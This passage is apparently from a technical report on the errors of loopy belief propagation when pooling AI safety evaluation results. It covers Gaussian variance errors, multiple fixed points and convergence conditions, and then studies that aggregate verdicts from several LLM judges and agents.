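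### The size of the error in a triangle

Inverting the precision matrix gives the true variance of each variable in the triangle:

$$\frac{1-r}{(1-2r)(1+r)}$$

The loopy variance follows from the message equation in Johnson, Chernyak and Chertkov (2009), in *Orbit-Product Representation and Correction of Gaussian Belief Propagation*. If α is the amount that each message subtracts from the precision of the variable receiving it, then at a fixed point α = r²/(1 − α). Each variable receives two messages, so its variance is 1/(1 − 2α), which works out as:

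$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-4r^2}}$$

Now suppose a safety limit lies 3 units above the pooled mean, and the evaluator wants the probability that the true value exceeds it.

| Partial correlation r | True variance | Loopy variance | True chance of exceeding the limit | Chance implied by the loopy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.45 | 3.79 | 2.29 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| −0.40 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

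With r = 0.45, an evaluator who accepts risks of up to 5% would approve the model based on the loopy figure but reject it based on the true one. The pooled mean is exactly right in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

In the last row, the error goes the other way and the variance is too large, although *Uncertainty Propagation in the Fast Fourier Transform* (2025) notes that people typically assume this method gives overconfident covariances. When all three links are negative, a single trip round the triangle has a negative weight, so the missing walks would have reduced the variance. Malioutov and colleagues prove that the loopy variance is never too large if every cycle has an even number of negative links. An evaluator can therefore often tell the direction of the error from the signs alone.

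Longer cycles cause less error. For a single cycle with equal partial correlations, adding up the covariances between the copies gives:

$$\text{true variance} = \text{loopy variance} \times \frac{1+Q}{1-Q}$$

Q is the same product of estimated correlations as in the correction for yes-or-no variables, where the fraction was inverted. With r = 0.45, the loopy variance is 2.29 for every cycle length, while the true variance is 3.79 for three variables, 2.79 for five and 2.34 for ten. Johnson and colleagues prove a more general bound on the error in the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of overall uncertainty. This bound also shrinks as the shortest cycle in the graph gets longer.

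### When the messages settle

These results depend on the messages settling, which Malioutov and colleagues show is guaranteed for models they call walk-summable. A model is walk-summable if the matrix of the absolute values of its partial correlations, with zeros on the diagonal, has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) below 1. The total weight of all the walks is then finite even when none of them cancel, and both the means and the variances converge. Every valid model whose links are all positive is walk-summable.

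For the triangle, the spectral radius is 2|r|, so r has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. On a single cycle, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A triangle with r = −0.6 is a valid Gaussian model in which each variable has a true variance of 1.82. But if all the messages update at once, belief propagation gives a variance of 3.57 after one round and −8 after two. A variance can't be negative, so this failure is at least easy to notice.

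On other graphs, the messages can converge slightly beyond the walk-summable limit. Malioutov and colleagues studied a cycle of four variables with one extra link across it. All five links have the same strength, and one is negative. The model is valid up to a strength of 0.5 and walk-summable up to about 0.390, and the messages converge up to about 0.399. Just below 0.399, the messages need many more rounds to converge, and the error in the variances becomes very large. Damping the messages made the means converge in every case where the variances converged, but it made no apparent difference to whether the variances converged.

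Belief propagation can fail on real networks too. Yang, Wang and Lan (2026) estimated the state of four simulated power grids in *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*. On the smallest grid, with 14 unknowns, ordinary belief propagation gave accurate means but less accurate variances. On the other three, with 118, 300 and 1,354 unknowns, it had not converged after 300 rounds. Researchers have developed several ways to correct the variances, including feedback message passing, which Yang and colleagues mention.

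A pool of evaluation scores may not need message passing. An evaluator can get exact means and variances by inverting the precision matrix, which takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of variables. A laptop can do this for a few hundred variables in well under a second. Loopy belief propagation makes more sense for far larger problems, or when the evidence has to stay with separate organisations.

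### Several scores from one judge

A shared judge causes the same problem with scores as with flags. Let H be a hazard's severity and J the judge's harshness, each with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each benchmark score is H + J plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and the scores average 3. Naive pooling treats the judge's harshness as if it were drawn independently for each score.

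| Scores from the same judge | Mean, naive | Mean, exact and loopy | Variance, naive | Variance, exact | Variance, loopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The loopy variances are even worse than the naive ones, because feedback between hazard and judge, as with the two flags, makes every score look more precise than it is. The means are exact because Weiss and Freeman's theorem also covers Bayesian networks in which a result has several causes.

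If the limit for H is 2, the true probability of exceeding it after five scores is 19%. Loopy belief propagation understates this risk at 8%, while naive pooling overstates it at 61%, so including the judge still brings the answer closer to the truth in this case. Merging the factors solves the problem here too. If the evaluator replaces the five scores with their average, which has a noise variance of 0.2, the graph becomes a tree and belief propagation gives the exact mean and variance.

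### An exact mean of the wrong model

Weiss and Freeman's theorem guarantees only the mean that the model implies. If the evaluator leaves the judge out, the graph is a tree and belief propagation is exact, but it gives the naive mean of 2.14 instead of 1.36. Wrong weights can cause almost as large an error. If the evaluator includes the judge but assumes that harshness has a variance of 0.25 when it is really 1, the mean after five scores is 2.07.

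The weights are hard to estimate from benchmark data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that developers don't run early benchmarks on recent models, and that many recent benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out, so some pairs of benchmarks may have few or no models with both scores. The standard way to estimate a sparse precision matrix, the graphical lasso, also penalises large entries, which tends to make the estimated links too weak. Small errors matter when the links are strong. In the triangle, estimating r as 0.40 when it is 0.45 would reduce the exact variance from 3.79 to 2.14, a larger error than the one from loopy belief propagation.

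Pass/fail outcomes are not Gaussian either, but the percentage of failures on a long test is often close enough to Gaussian if the questions are independent and the failure rate isn't near 0% or 100%. Dangerous behaviour, however, is often rare. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the usual Gaussian formula gives an error bar of zero width, even though a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts would get the same result about 7% of the time.

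Some non-Gaussian problems become nearly Gaussian as messages spread. *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (Yates, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for variables far from any direct evidence, as long as each link depends only on the difference between two variables and no single link dominates the uncertainty. Direct evidence keeps its own shape if it is confident enough, which in a chain means that its variance is less than about six times that of a link. The Gaussian approximation is therefore a poor choice for a hazard variable with several decisive test results attached to it.

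The five flags in the running example left two main explanations, one with a real hazard and one without, that were about equally likely. A similar conflict between continuous scores could produce one peak at high severity and another at low severity. A Gaussian approximation has only one peak, so it would put the most likely severity somewhere in between, which fits neither explanation.

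## Why can the calculation oscillate or give several answers, and how large are its errors?

With yes-or-no hazards, the message equations can have several solutions if the graph has more than one cycle. The answer an evaluator gets may then depend on the order of the updates, and sometimes the messages never settle. When they do settle, the error can be a fraction of a percentage point or more than 30 points, so smooth convergence doesn't mean the error is small.

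### Five flags from one judge

The running example is small enough to work out in full. The hazard H and the over-flagging judge J each have a prior probability of 0.2, and the evaluator keeps the flag factors separate instead of merging them. Let a be the likelihood ratio in a flag factor's message to H, and b the ratio in its message to J. The n flag factors are identical, so at a fixed point they all send the same messages. J's message to any one of them combines the prior odds of 0.25 with the ratios from the other n − 1. The flag table then gives:

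$$a = \frac{0.8 + 0.225\,b^{\,n-1}}{0.1 + 0.2\,b^{\,n-1}}$$

Swapping a and b gives the other equation. The belief in H has odds of 0.25 × aⁿ, and the belief in J has odds of 0.25 × bⁿ.

For up to four flags, these equations have a single solution, in which a equals b. It gives the loopy beliefs found earlier for two, three and four flags. With five flags there are three solutions:

| Five flags | Belief that the hazard is real | Belief that the judge over-flags |
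|---|---|---|
| Solution favouring the hazard | 0.944 | 0.425 |
| Solution favouring the judge | 0.425 | 0.944 |
| Balanced solution | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Exact | 0.592 | 0.592 |

Suppose the evaluator updates the messages to H first. J still has only its prior, so the flags look independent, and the belief in H rises to the naive figure of 0.991. The messages to J are then computed with the hazard almost certain. A real hazard explains the flags, so the belief that the judge over-flags drops to 0.335. That makes the flags look trustworthy and keeps the belief in H high, and the beliefs settle at 0.944 for the hazard and 0.425 for the judge. If the evaluator updates the messages to J first, the two values swap. The same evidence and model therefore give a hazard probability of 94% or 42%, depending on the order in which the program updates the messages.

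If all the messages update at once, they never settle:

| Round | Belief in H, and also in J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.377 |
| Later rounds | alternates between 0.944 and 0.425 |

The alternation occurs because each new message to H depends only on the previous round's messages to J, and vice versa. A simultaneous run therefore interleaves two sequential runs, one that began with H and one that began with J. The evaluator sees the high number from each run in odd rounds and the low number in even rounds.

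Damping, which averages each new message with the old one, stops the alternation. If H and J start with the same messages, both beliefs then settle at 0.727. But this solution is unstable, because any difference between H and J, even a rounding error, grows by about 6% a round until the beliefs reach one of the lopsided solutions.

A small change to the model has the same effect. Raising the prior probability of an over-flagging judge from 0.20 to 0.22 only lowers the exact probability of the hazard from 0.592 to 0.572. But the balanced solution and the one favouring the hazard both disappear, so every update order gives 0.397. With ten flags and the original priors, the algorithm gives 0.998 or 0.457, depending on the update order, while the exact answer is 0.644.

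Merging the five flag factors would avoid these problems and give 0.592. Watanabe (2026) notes in *Counting the Fixed Points of Binary Belief Propagation* that merging parallel factors changes the belief propagation equations but not the underlying probabilities. In larger graphs, where factors join different pairs of variables, they can't be merged this way, but the same competition between explanations can still occur.

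### The Bethe free energy

The several answers are easier to understand as low points in a landscape. Exact inference is equivalent to a minimisation problem. For any probability distribution q over all the combinations x of the unknowns, define the free energy as:

$$G(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{\prod_f f(x)}$$

This function is shaped like a bowl, and its single lowest point is the true distribution given the evidence. But q needs a number for every combination, and a large graph has too many combinations.

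The Bethe free energy, named after the physicist Hans Bethe, replaces q with a much smaller set of numbers. It uses one belief $b_i$ for each variable and one belief $b_f$ for each factor, covering the variables attached to that factor. These only have to agree with one another where they overlap:

$$F_{\text{Bethe}} = \sum_f \sum b_f \ln\frac{b_f}{f} \;-\; \sum_i (d_i-1)\sum b_i \ln b_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of factors attached to variable $i$. The first part counts each variable's uncertainty once for every factor it touches, and the second part removes the extra counts. This gives the exact free energy on a tree. On a graph with cycles it is an approximation, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) points out that the resulting beliefs generally aren't the marginals of any valid joint distribution.

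Watanabe credits Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss with showing that the fixed points of belief propagation are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. At these points the energy surface is flat, as at the bottom of a valley or the top of a pass between two valleys. With five flags, the two lopsided solutions are valleys with a Bethe free energy of 2.541. The balanced solution is so fragile because it is the pass between them, at 2.558.

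According to *Adaptive Variational Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Leisenberger and Pernkopf, 2025), the Bethe free energy is bowl-shaped everywhere only if the graph has at most one cycle. Two flags from one judge make one cycle, so they can't produce competing answers, whatever numbers the evaluator puts in the table. With three or more flags, whether competing answers can occur depends on those numbers.

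Watanabe's formula bounds the number of solutions by counting certain subsets of the graph's edges. For five flags the bound is 112, but that includes solutions with negative or complex messages, which mean nothing as probabilities. Only three solutions have positive messages. A later paper, *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (Watanabe, 2026), proved that the number of solutions is finite for every finite set of couplings and evidence. It also describes how a continuous curve of solutions can fold back on itself as the evidence changes, so that a single level of evidence has several answers. In the running example, two of the three solutions meet and vanish at a fold when the judge's prior is somewhere between 0.20 and 0.22.

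Computing all the solutions and keeping the one with the lowest Bethe free energy does not always give the most accurate answer. Knoll disproved the common conjecture that it does, and found that accuracy varies widely between fixed points. With five flags, for example, the balanced solution has the highest Bethe free energy of the three, but its error for the hazard is 14 points, compared with 35 and 17 for the others.

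The starting point also matters in larger graphs. Leisenberger and Pernkopf found that, in models where all the couplings favour agreement, random starting points often led to less accurate minima than a method that begins with no couplings and gradually strengthens them, although both methods usually ended up minimising the same Bethe free energy.

### When only one answer is possible

Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, derived conditions that guarantee a single answer from any starting messages. ("Sum-product" is another name for belief propagation.) For yes-or-no variables and factors that join pairs, the coupling strength they use can be written as:

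$$t = \left|\frac{\sqrt{f_{00}f_{11}} - \sqrt{f_{01}f_{10}}}{\sqrt{f_{00}f_{11}} + \sqrt{f_{01}f_{10}}}\right|$$

The four f's are the entries in the factor's table, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A factor that favours agreement by m to 1 has t = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

When the evidence arriving at a factor changes, the factor passes on at most a fraction t of that change, measured in log-odds. A variable with d pair factors combines the messages from d − 1 of them to form its message to the remaining one, so a round of updates multiplies the largest difference between two sets of messages by at most (d − 1)t. If (d − 1)t is below 1 for every variable, the messages from any two starting points get closer in each round and converge to the same fixed point. Mooij and Kappen also give a sharper version, which uses the spectral radius of a matrix to bound the difference over many rounds, and another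 that accounts for direct evidence.

The flag table has t = 5/11, or about 0.45. The next table compares the guaranteed factor with the actual one near the balanced solution when all messages update at once. The error shrinks if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

| Flags | Guaranteed factor per round | Actual factor per round | Loopy belief in H | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.577 | 0.553 |
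| 3 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.691 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.11 | 0.944, 0.727 or 0.425 | 0.592 |

The condition guarantees a single answer for up to three flags. Four flags don't meet it, but they may still give a single answer because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. With four flags the messages do converge, but each round removes only about 4% of the remaining error.

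Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. In the triangle of flaws, where each factor favours agreement by 9 to 1, t is 0.8 and each variable has two neighbours. The factor per round is therefore at most 0.8, so the algorithm is certain to converge to a single answer. It converges to 0.902, but the exact probability is 0.70. Mooij and Kappen state that convergence doesn't settle whether the answer is accurate. They also report the "folklore" among researchers that the approximation is usually poor when the algorithm doesn't converge by itself, so forcing it to converge by damping tends to give a poor answer.

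Watanabe proved that strong enough direct evidence about every variable also removes the extra solutions, leaving only one with positive messages. In the running example, adding the human red team's finding, with its likelihood ratio of 6, to the five flags leaves the equations with a single solution. Near that solution, each round removes about three quarters of the remaining distance to it. But the solution gives the hazard a probability of 99.5%, while the exact probability is 89.7%. The algorithm therefore puts the chance that the model is harmless at 0.45%, when it is really 10.3%. Fast convergence is a sign of a small error when the graph has a single cycle, but this example has four independent cycles, so that rule doesn't hold.

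Researchers have also proved convergence for particular kinds of graph. *On the Convergence of Belief Propagation for Multipath Data Association* (2026) proves it for a cyclic graph that radar-style tracking systems use to match signals to targets. The updates reach the same fixed point from any starting messages. The proof relies on the special form of that graph's updates, so it doesn't carry over to an evaluator's graph of judges and hazards.

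### Oscillation in medical diagnosis

In the best-known experiment on these problems, Murphy and colleagues compared loopy beliefs with exact probabilities on four networks. PYRAMID was an artificial layered network with random probability tables and evidence only in the bottom layer. The toyQMR network was a small imitation of a diagnostic network, with random links between diseases and symptoms. ALARM was a real network for monitoring patients in intensive care. QMR-DT was the large diagnostic model, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 possible findings.

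In the initial tests on the first three networks, the algorithm always converged, after averages of 10.2, 8.7 and 14.6 rounds. Its beliefs were close to the exact probabilities, even though these graphs had many short cycles, which might have been expected to cause trouble. Murphy and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from 200 random samples, and on ALARM those estimates were only weakly correlated with the exact values.

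For QMR-DT, only the four cases with fewer than 20 positive findings could be checked, because exact inference took too long on the others. The algorithm did not converge on any of the four. After about two rounds, its belief for nearly every disease began to alternate between two very different values. The exact probability often lay between the two, but not always.

Diseases in QMR-DT typically have prior probabilities of around one in a thousand, whereas the priors in toyQMR were random numbers between 0 and 1. Murphy and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the oscillation. When they lowered the priors in toyQMR and set each finding to positive or negative at random, the calculation rarely converged. When they gave QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1 and changed nothing else, the calculation converged to accurate beliefs in all four cases. Weak links between diseases and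 symptoms could also cause oscillation.

Surprising evidence alone can't explain the oscillation. It was a possible explanation because a model with rare diseases and weak links predicts few positive findings. But when PYRAMID was given evidence that was unlikely under its model, the calculation still converged in 98 of 100 trials, and in all 100 with a looser definition of convergence.

They also tried two simple repairs. The first, averaging the two alternating values, gave very poor results because the exact probability was usually not midway between them. With five flags in the running example, averaging 0.944 and 0.425 gives 0.685, which is 9 points too high. The second was momentum, another name for damping. Giving the old message a weight of 0.1 made three of the four QMR-DT cases converge, but some of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong. Such errors are to be expected, because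 damping changes the route to a fixed point but not the fixed points themselves.

Damping can also fail to make the algorithm converge. For Gaussian models that are not walk-summable, Cseke and Heskes suggested that enough damping, from a suitable starting point, makes the algorithm converge whenever the Bethe free energy has a single finite local minimum. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the variances converge to the only minimum of the Bethe free energy, but the means diverge from almost every starting point, however strong the damping. The paper also cites models with discrete variables whose single fixed point the algorithm doesn't reach.

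The algorithm can converge and still give beliefs that are wrong by 10 points or more, as it does for the triangle and for the five flags with a red-team finding. Murphy and colleagues suggested that convergence might be a useful test of whether the method suits a problem. This was a fair reading of their four networks, where the beliefs were good whenever the undamped algorithm converged.

### Rare hazards with many positive findings

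An evaluator's graph could easily resemble QMR-DT. It models red-team reports with the same noisy-or factors that QMR-DT uses for medical findings. The most serious hazards are probably rare, so their priors would be low. People also tend to report what they found and omit what they looked for but didn't find, so many of the findings would be positive.

In the running example, this combination causes trouble when both priors are lowered from 0.2 to 0.01 and the judge flags four benchmarks. Four flags would be very surprising if the model were harmless and the judge sound, so probably the model is hazardous or the judge is unsound. Both are rare, so they are very unlikely to occur together. The exact probability of the hazard is therefore close to one half, at 0.498.

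Loopy belief propagation can't represent this "one or the other" conclusion properly, because it passes separate summaries of H and J. In the first round, each looks like the only explanation, so both beliefs rise sharply. In the next round, each looks unnecessary because the other seems nearly certain, so both fall sharply. With simultaneous updates, the beliefs end up alternating between 0.955 and 0.036. If the updates are sequential, their order determines which of these values the hazard gets. With priors of 0.2, this happened only at the fifth flag, so lower priors made the algorithm fail sooner.

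If the two rare causes aren't equally rare, the algorithm may settle on one answer that is seriously wrong. Suppose the hazard still has a prior of 1%, but 5% of judges over-flag. After four flags, the exact probability of the hazard is 17.2%. Loopy belief propagation converges from any start to its single fixed point, which puts the hazard at 1.8%. It attributes the flags almost entirely to the judge, giving a 99.3% probability that the judge over-flags when the exact figure is 83.8%. An evaluator who investigates any hazard above 5% would miss this one and would see no sign of a problem in how the messages behave.

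This mechanism may also partly explain what happened in QMR-DT, where several rare diseases could explain each symptom, although Murphy and colleagues didn't establish the full cause. The danger to evaluators is greatest in graphs that are too large for exact inference. If a graph has only a handful of hazards and judges, evaluators have no reason to accept such errors because they can compute the answer exactly.

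### How large the errors are in practice

Many published examples look much better than this. In Winn's test of job candidates, the messages stopped changing by the fourth trip round the cycle, and both beliefs were within 1.5 percentage points of the exact values.

The correction for a single cycle explains both errors. It shrinks every belief's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, about 3% here. The belief in the likelier skill is 0.809, which is 0.309 above 0.5, and shrinking that distance by 3% gives the exact value of 0.800. The belief in the other skill is 0.010, which is 0.490 below 0.5, and the same correction raises it to about 0.024. A small overconfidence that hardly affects the belief in a likely skill can therefore remove more than half the probability of an unlikely one.

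*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports even better results on five small graphs with one or two cycles. Each graph was tested with 100 random sets of factors, with table entries between 0.1 and 1. The algorithm converged, and the beliefs were exact for practical purposes. This fits the theory, because random tables rarely produce strong couplings all the way round a cycle. An evaluator's tables are different, because a good test should have a strong coupling to its hazard, and several verdicts from one judge involve the same two variables.

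The most systematic measurements come from *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation*, which used 1,600 random models on grids of two sizes, fully linked graphs with ten variables, and random graphs with 25 variables. Half the models had only couplings that favour agreement, and the other half also had couplings that favour disagreement. The experiment strengthened each model's couplings in small steps, minimised the Bethe free energy from 100 random starting points at each step, and compared the results with exact inference.

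The paper also proves a condition on coupling strength under which the Bethe free energy is bowl-shaped in the region that matters. If the variables i and j have $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours, with at least three each, a factor between them that favours agreement by m to 1 has to satisfy:

$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{m} < \frac{4}{(d_i-1)(d_j-1)-1}$$

The limit is 3 to 1 for two variables with three neighbours each, about 2.1 to 1 if one has three and the other has five, and 5 to 3 if both have five. When all variables have the same number of neighbours and all couplings are equally strong, the threshold is the same as in Mooij and Kappen's condition. Direct evidence doesn't enter the formula because it can move the minima of the landscape but can't change its curvature.

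The approximation was mostly accurate while the free energy was bowl-shaped. Once it no longer was, errors rose steeply in models whose couplings all favoured agreement. They were already considerable at the coupling strength where Mooij and Kappen's condition stopped guaranteeing a single answer. That condition is cautious, so multiple answers probably appear only at even stronger couplings. Some models therefore have a single answer that is inaccurate. Beliefs about pairs of variables deteriorated before beliefs about single variables.

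With a mixture of couplings, the errors grew more slowly and stayed smaller. Leisenberger and Pernkopf found the same contrast in their 2025 experiments, averaging results over 100 models at each setting. Accuracy fell suddenly past a threshold when all the couplings favoured agreement, but gradually when the couplings were mixed. They link the sudden fall to double counting, which creates new minima and pushes the beliefs towards 0 or 1.

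An evaluator's graph is open to the sudden kind of failure if every verdict is a flag, even though H and J compete to explain each flag. The evaluator can redefine J as "the judge is sound" without changing the probabilities, and every competing factor then favours agreement, so the graph doesn't belong in the mixed group.

In the earlier example with nine judges and ten benchmarks, each judge has ten neighbours. So does each benchmark's variable for how bad the answers were, since it is joined to nine judges and the hazard. With ten neighbours each, the formula guarantees a bowl shape only for couplings weaker than 5 to 4. A flag with the running example's probabilities has a coupling equivalent to 8 to 3, far above that limit. A pass has a weaker coupling, equivalent to 3 to 2, and the opposite sign. The algorithm would therefore probably be least reliable when all the judges flag everything,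 which is also when the evaluator most needs to know whether the hazard is real.

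## What have trials on AI outputs and similar data found?

No published study seems to have run loopy belief propagation on pooled safety results and scored its probabilities against known truth. Such a study would need models with known flaws, probably planted by researchers, and several overlapping tests of each model. Studies of related methods on related data give good reasons to model what the sources have in common, but weaker reasons to pass messages repeatedly.

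Five papers from 2026 come closest to testing loopy belief propagation on AI safety evaluations. Four combine the outputs of language models. The fifth, *GPU-Accelerated Belief Propagation for Program Analysis* (Feng and Zhang, 2026), ran loopy belief propagation itself, but on alarms from bug-finding tools.

| Work | What it combines | Inference | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berti-Equille | Answers from 13 LLM agents | Mean-field | Accuracy, ranking of agents |
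| *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* | Verdicts from six LLM judges | Pseudo-likelihood | Accuracy |
| *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* | Answer probabilities from several LLMs | Averaged messages | Accuracy, cost |
| Lv and colleagues | A judge's scores on linked criteria | One pass of messages | Quality of trained models, error against exact inference |
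| Feng and Zhang | Alarms about possible bugs | Loopy belief propagation | Ranking of alarms, speed |

None of these measurements tests calibration, which is whether claims given a probability of 80% are true about 80% of the time. A method that gives the right answer a probability of 51% has the same accuracy as one that gives it 99%, but the difference matters to an evaluator with a danger threshold.

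### Thirteen agents on five base models

Berti-Equille asked 13 LLM agents multiple-choice questions and tried to recover the right answers without an answer key. The agents ran on only five base models. Six used Llama 3.2 with different prompts and settings, and each answered 43% to 49% of 160 MMLU questions correctly. Four used Qwen2.5 and scored 76% to 83%. The other three each used its own base model and scored 61% to 63%.

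The method builds on the Dawid-Skene model, a standard model for crowdsourcing. In the simple version used here, each agent, independently of the others, gives the right answer with a single unknown probability, called its reliability, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The algorithm first scores each possible answer by adding up the agents' votes, giving more weight to agents it estimates to be reliable. It then raises its reliability estimates for agents whose answers scored well, and repeats both steps.

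Berti-Equille added a weight $w_a$ that shrinks the vote of any agent with near-copies in the pool. In simplified form, the belief that v is the right answer to question q is:

$$\log b_q(v) = \text{constant} + \sum_a w_a \log P(\text{answer of agent } a \mid v \text{ is right})$$

One version sets the weight to 1 divided by the number of agents with the same base model. Each Llama agent then has a sixth of a vote and each Qwen agent a quarter, so the pool casts five votes instead of 13. These are the average accuracies over 40 random halves of each question set:

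| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| Iterated, no weights | 0.513 | 0.969 | 0.566 | 0.849 |
| One weighted vote, no iteration | 0.717 | 0.976 | 0.599 | 0.877 |
| Iterated, with weights | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
| Best single agent, chosen using labels | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

Without weights, iteration lowered accuracy on MMLU from 0.624 in the first round, which is a majority vote, to 0.513 after 18 rounds. The six Llama agents often agreed with one another, so the algorithm gave them high reliability estimates and counted their votes more, which raised those estimates further. Dawid and Skene's own algorithm matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time.

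With weights, the accuracy rose to 0.716, but a single weighted vote did just as well, so iteration didn't contribute to the gain. Iteration did produce useful estimates of the agents' reliability. These estimates had a rank correlation of +0.94 with the agents' true accuracy, while Dawid and Skene's algorithm gave −0.62, so it ranked the agents roughly backwards. The weighted method's advantage was smaller on a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions (0.707 against 0.674) but still statistically significant. On the other three benchmarks, the method was not significantly better than a majority vote.

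The paper calls this method belief propagation but explains that it uses mean-field inference, not sum-product. Mean-field inference approximates the joint distribution by treating the unknowns as independent, and updates each one using the current beliefs about the rest. Unlike sum-product, it has no rule that a message must leave out information that came from its recipient. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much error the graph's cycles would cause in sum-product inference.

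The collapse without weights probably comes from the statistical model rather than the approximation. Dawid and Skene's algorithm does its inference differently and still fell to 0.500 on the same questions. Both methods leave out the base models that the agents share, which is the same mistake as leaving a shared judge out of the graph.

### Independent agents and the crowdsourcing results

Iteration looks better in crowdsourcing theory because the theory assumes independent workers. Ok and colleagues' proof that belief propagation is close to optimal also relies on sparse random assignment, which makes short cycles rare. The LLM experiment breaks both assumptions. All 13 agents answered all 160 questions, which created about 990,000 short cycles of two agents and two questions each.

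Berti-Equille also ran a simulation with 13 independent agents, whose accuracies ranged from 0.30 to 0.92. Every agent again answered all 160 questions. Dawid and Skene's algorithm reached 0.992, compared with 0.978 for a majority vote, and the unweighted iterative method also beat the vote. Iteration therefore worked on a dense set of answers when the errors were independent, which suggests that the agents' shared errors caused the collapse on MMLU. The simulation provides little evidence about sum-product messages, because neither method uses them.

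Weighting makes the results slightly worse when the agents are independent. A version that estimates the weights from how often agents agree scored 0.983 in the same simulation, below the unweighted methods, because good agents agree simply by being right.

### When the largest group is right

That loss can be much larger in a real pool. Berti-Equille tested 713 subsets of the agents on each of the four benchmarks. On MMLU, when the largest group of agents with a shared base model was not the most accurate group, weighting beat majority vote in 98% of the random subsets, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, weighting did worse than majority vote in 84% of the random subsets, with a median loss of 3 percentage points.

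Adding copies of the best agent had a similar effect. With ten slightly noisy copies in the pool, majority vote's accuracy on MMLU rose from 0.612 to 0.808. The weighted method stayed at 0.71 to 0.72 because it treated the copies as one group and discounted their correct answers. Unweighted iteration, which had done badly on the original pool, reached 0.825.

The opposite test added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each ARC question. Majority-vote accuracy collapsed once these agents outnumbered the real ones. Weighting by base model kept accuracy at about 0.86 when the method was given the artificial agents' common origin. When it had to detect the group from raw agreement, accuracy was about 0.72.

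A more sophisticated version, which looked for agents that shared errors, reached only about 0.46. It had no answer key, so it classified answers as errors based on its own current beliefs. Once the group that was wrong became the majority, those beliefs matched the group's answers, and its members appeared to make no errors. An evaluator who estimates the correlation between judges' errors without outside labels faces the same circularity.

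A fixed discount is crude. In the running example, counting five flags from one judge as a single vote would give a hazard probability of 0.461, while the exact answer is 0.592. Berti-Equille describes the weights as a heuristic and leaves a proper model of dependence, such as a hidden variable for each group, to future work. The shared-cause variables in a factor graph provide such a model.

But a hidden variable wouldn't remove the need for outside evidence. If a group of agents often agrees, they may all be right or may all make the same mistakes, and their answers alone may not show which. Berti-Equille tried to predict when weighting would help, using two statistics that need no labels. Across all the benchmarks, the statistics did little better than chance, scoring 0.53 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

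On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, picking the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions beat every aggregator tested. On MMLU, this gave an accuracy of 0.805, compared with 0.711 for the weighted method, and five labels were enough to do better. Tuning the weighted method on so few labels made it less accurate, with ten labels giving only 0.669, lower than setting it without any.

Safety evaluators may need more than 20 labels. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 20 contains one harmful answer on average, which is too few to find out which judge misses the most harm. If evaluators are looking for a hazard in the model itself, each label requires a whole model that someone has shown to have or lack the flaw. The judges in the experiment were also open models with at most 14 billion parameters, much weaker than those an evaluator could use now. There is evidence that more accurate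 models share more of their mistakes, which suggests that newer models would be no less redundant.

### Modelling the links between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* represents the dependence between judges directly. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each pair of yes-or-no variables a coupling. If $x_j$ is 1 when judge j flags an answer and 0 when it doesn't, the probability of a set of verdicts is:

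$$P(x_1,\dots,x_K \mid Y=y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}x_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)}x_jx_k\Big)$$

Y is the true label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". $h_j$ sets how readily judge j flags an answer, and the coupling $W_{jk}$ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to flag the same answers. Both can depend on the label. If the couplings are the same for both labels, they cancel out of the odds, and the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights already allow for the dependence. If the couplings differ, agreement between two judges is itself evidence about the label, and no weighted vote can use it fully.

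The paper's theorem about naive pooling is easier to understand with numbers. This case satisfies its conditions, with a very large number of judges and harmful content in half of all answers:

- If an answer is harmless, 25% of the judges flag it.
- If an answer is harmful, there is a 70% chance that 93% of the judges flag it and a 30% chance that only 7% do.

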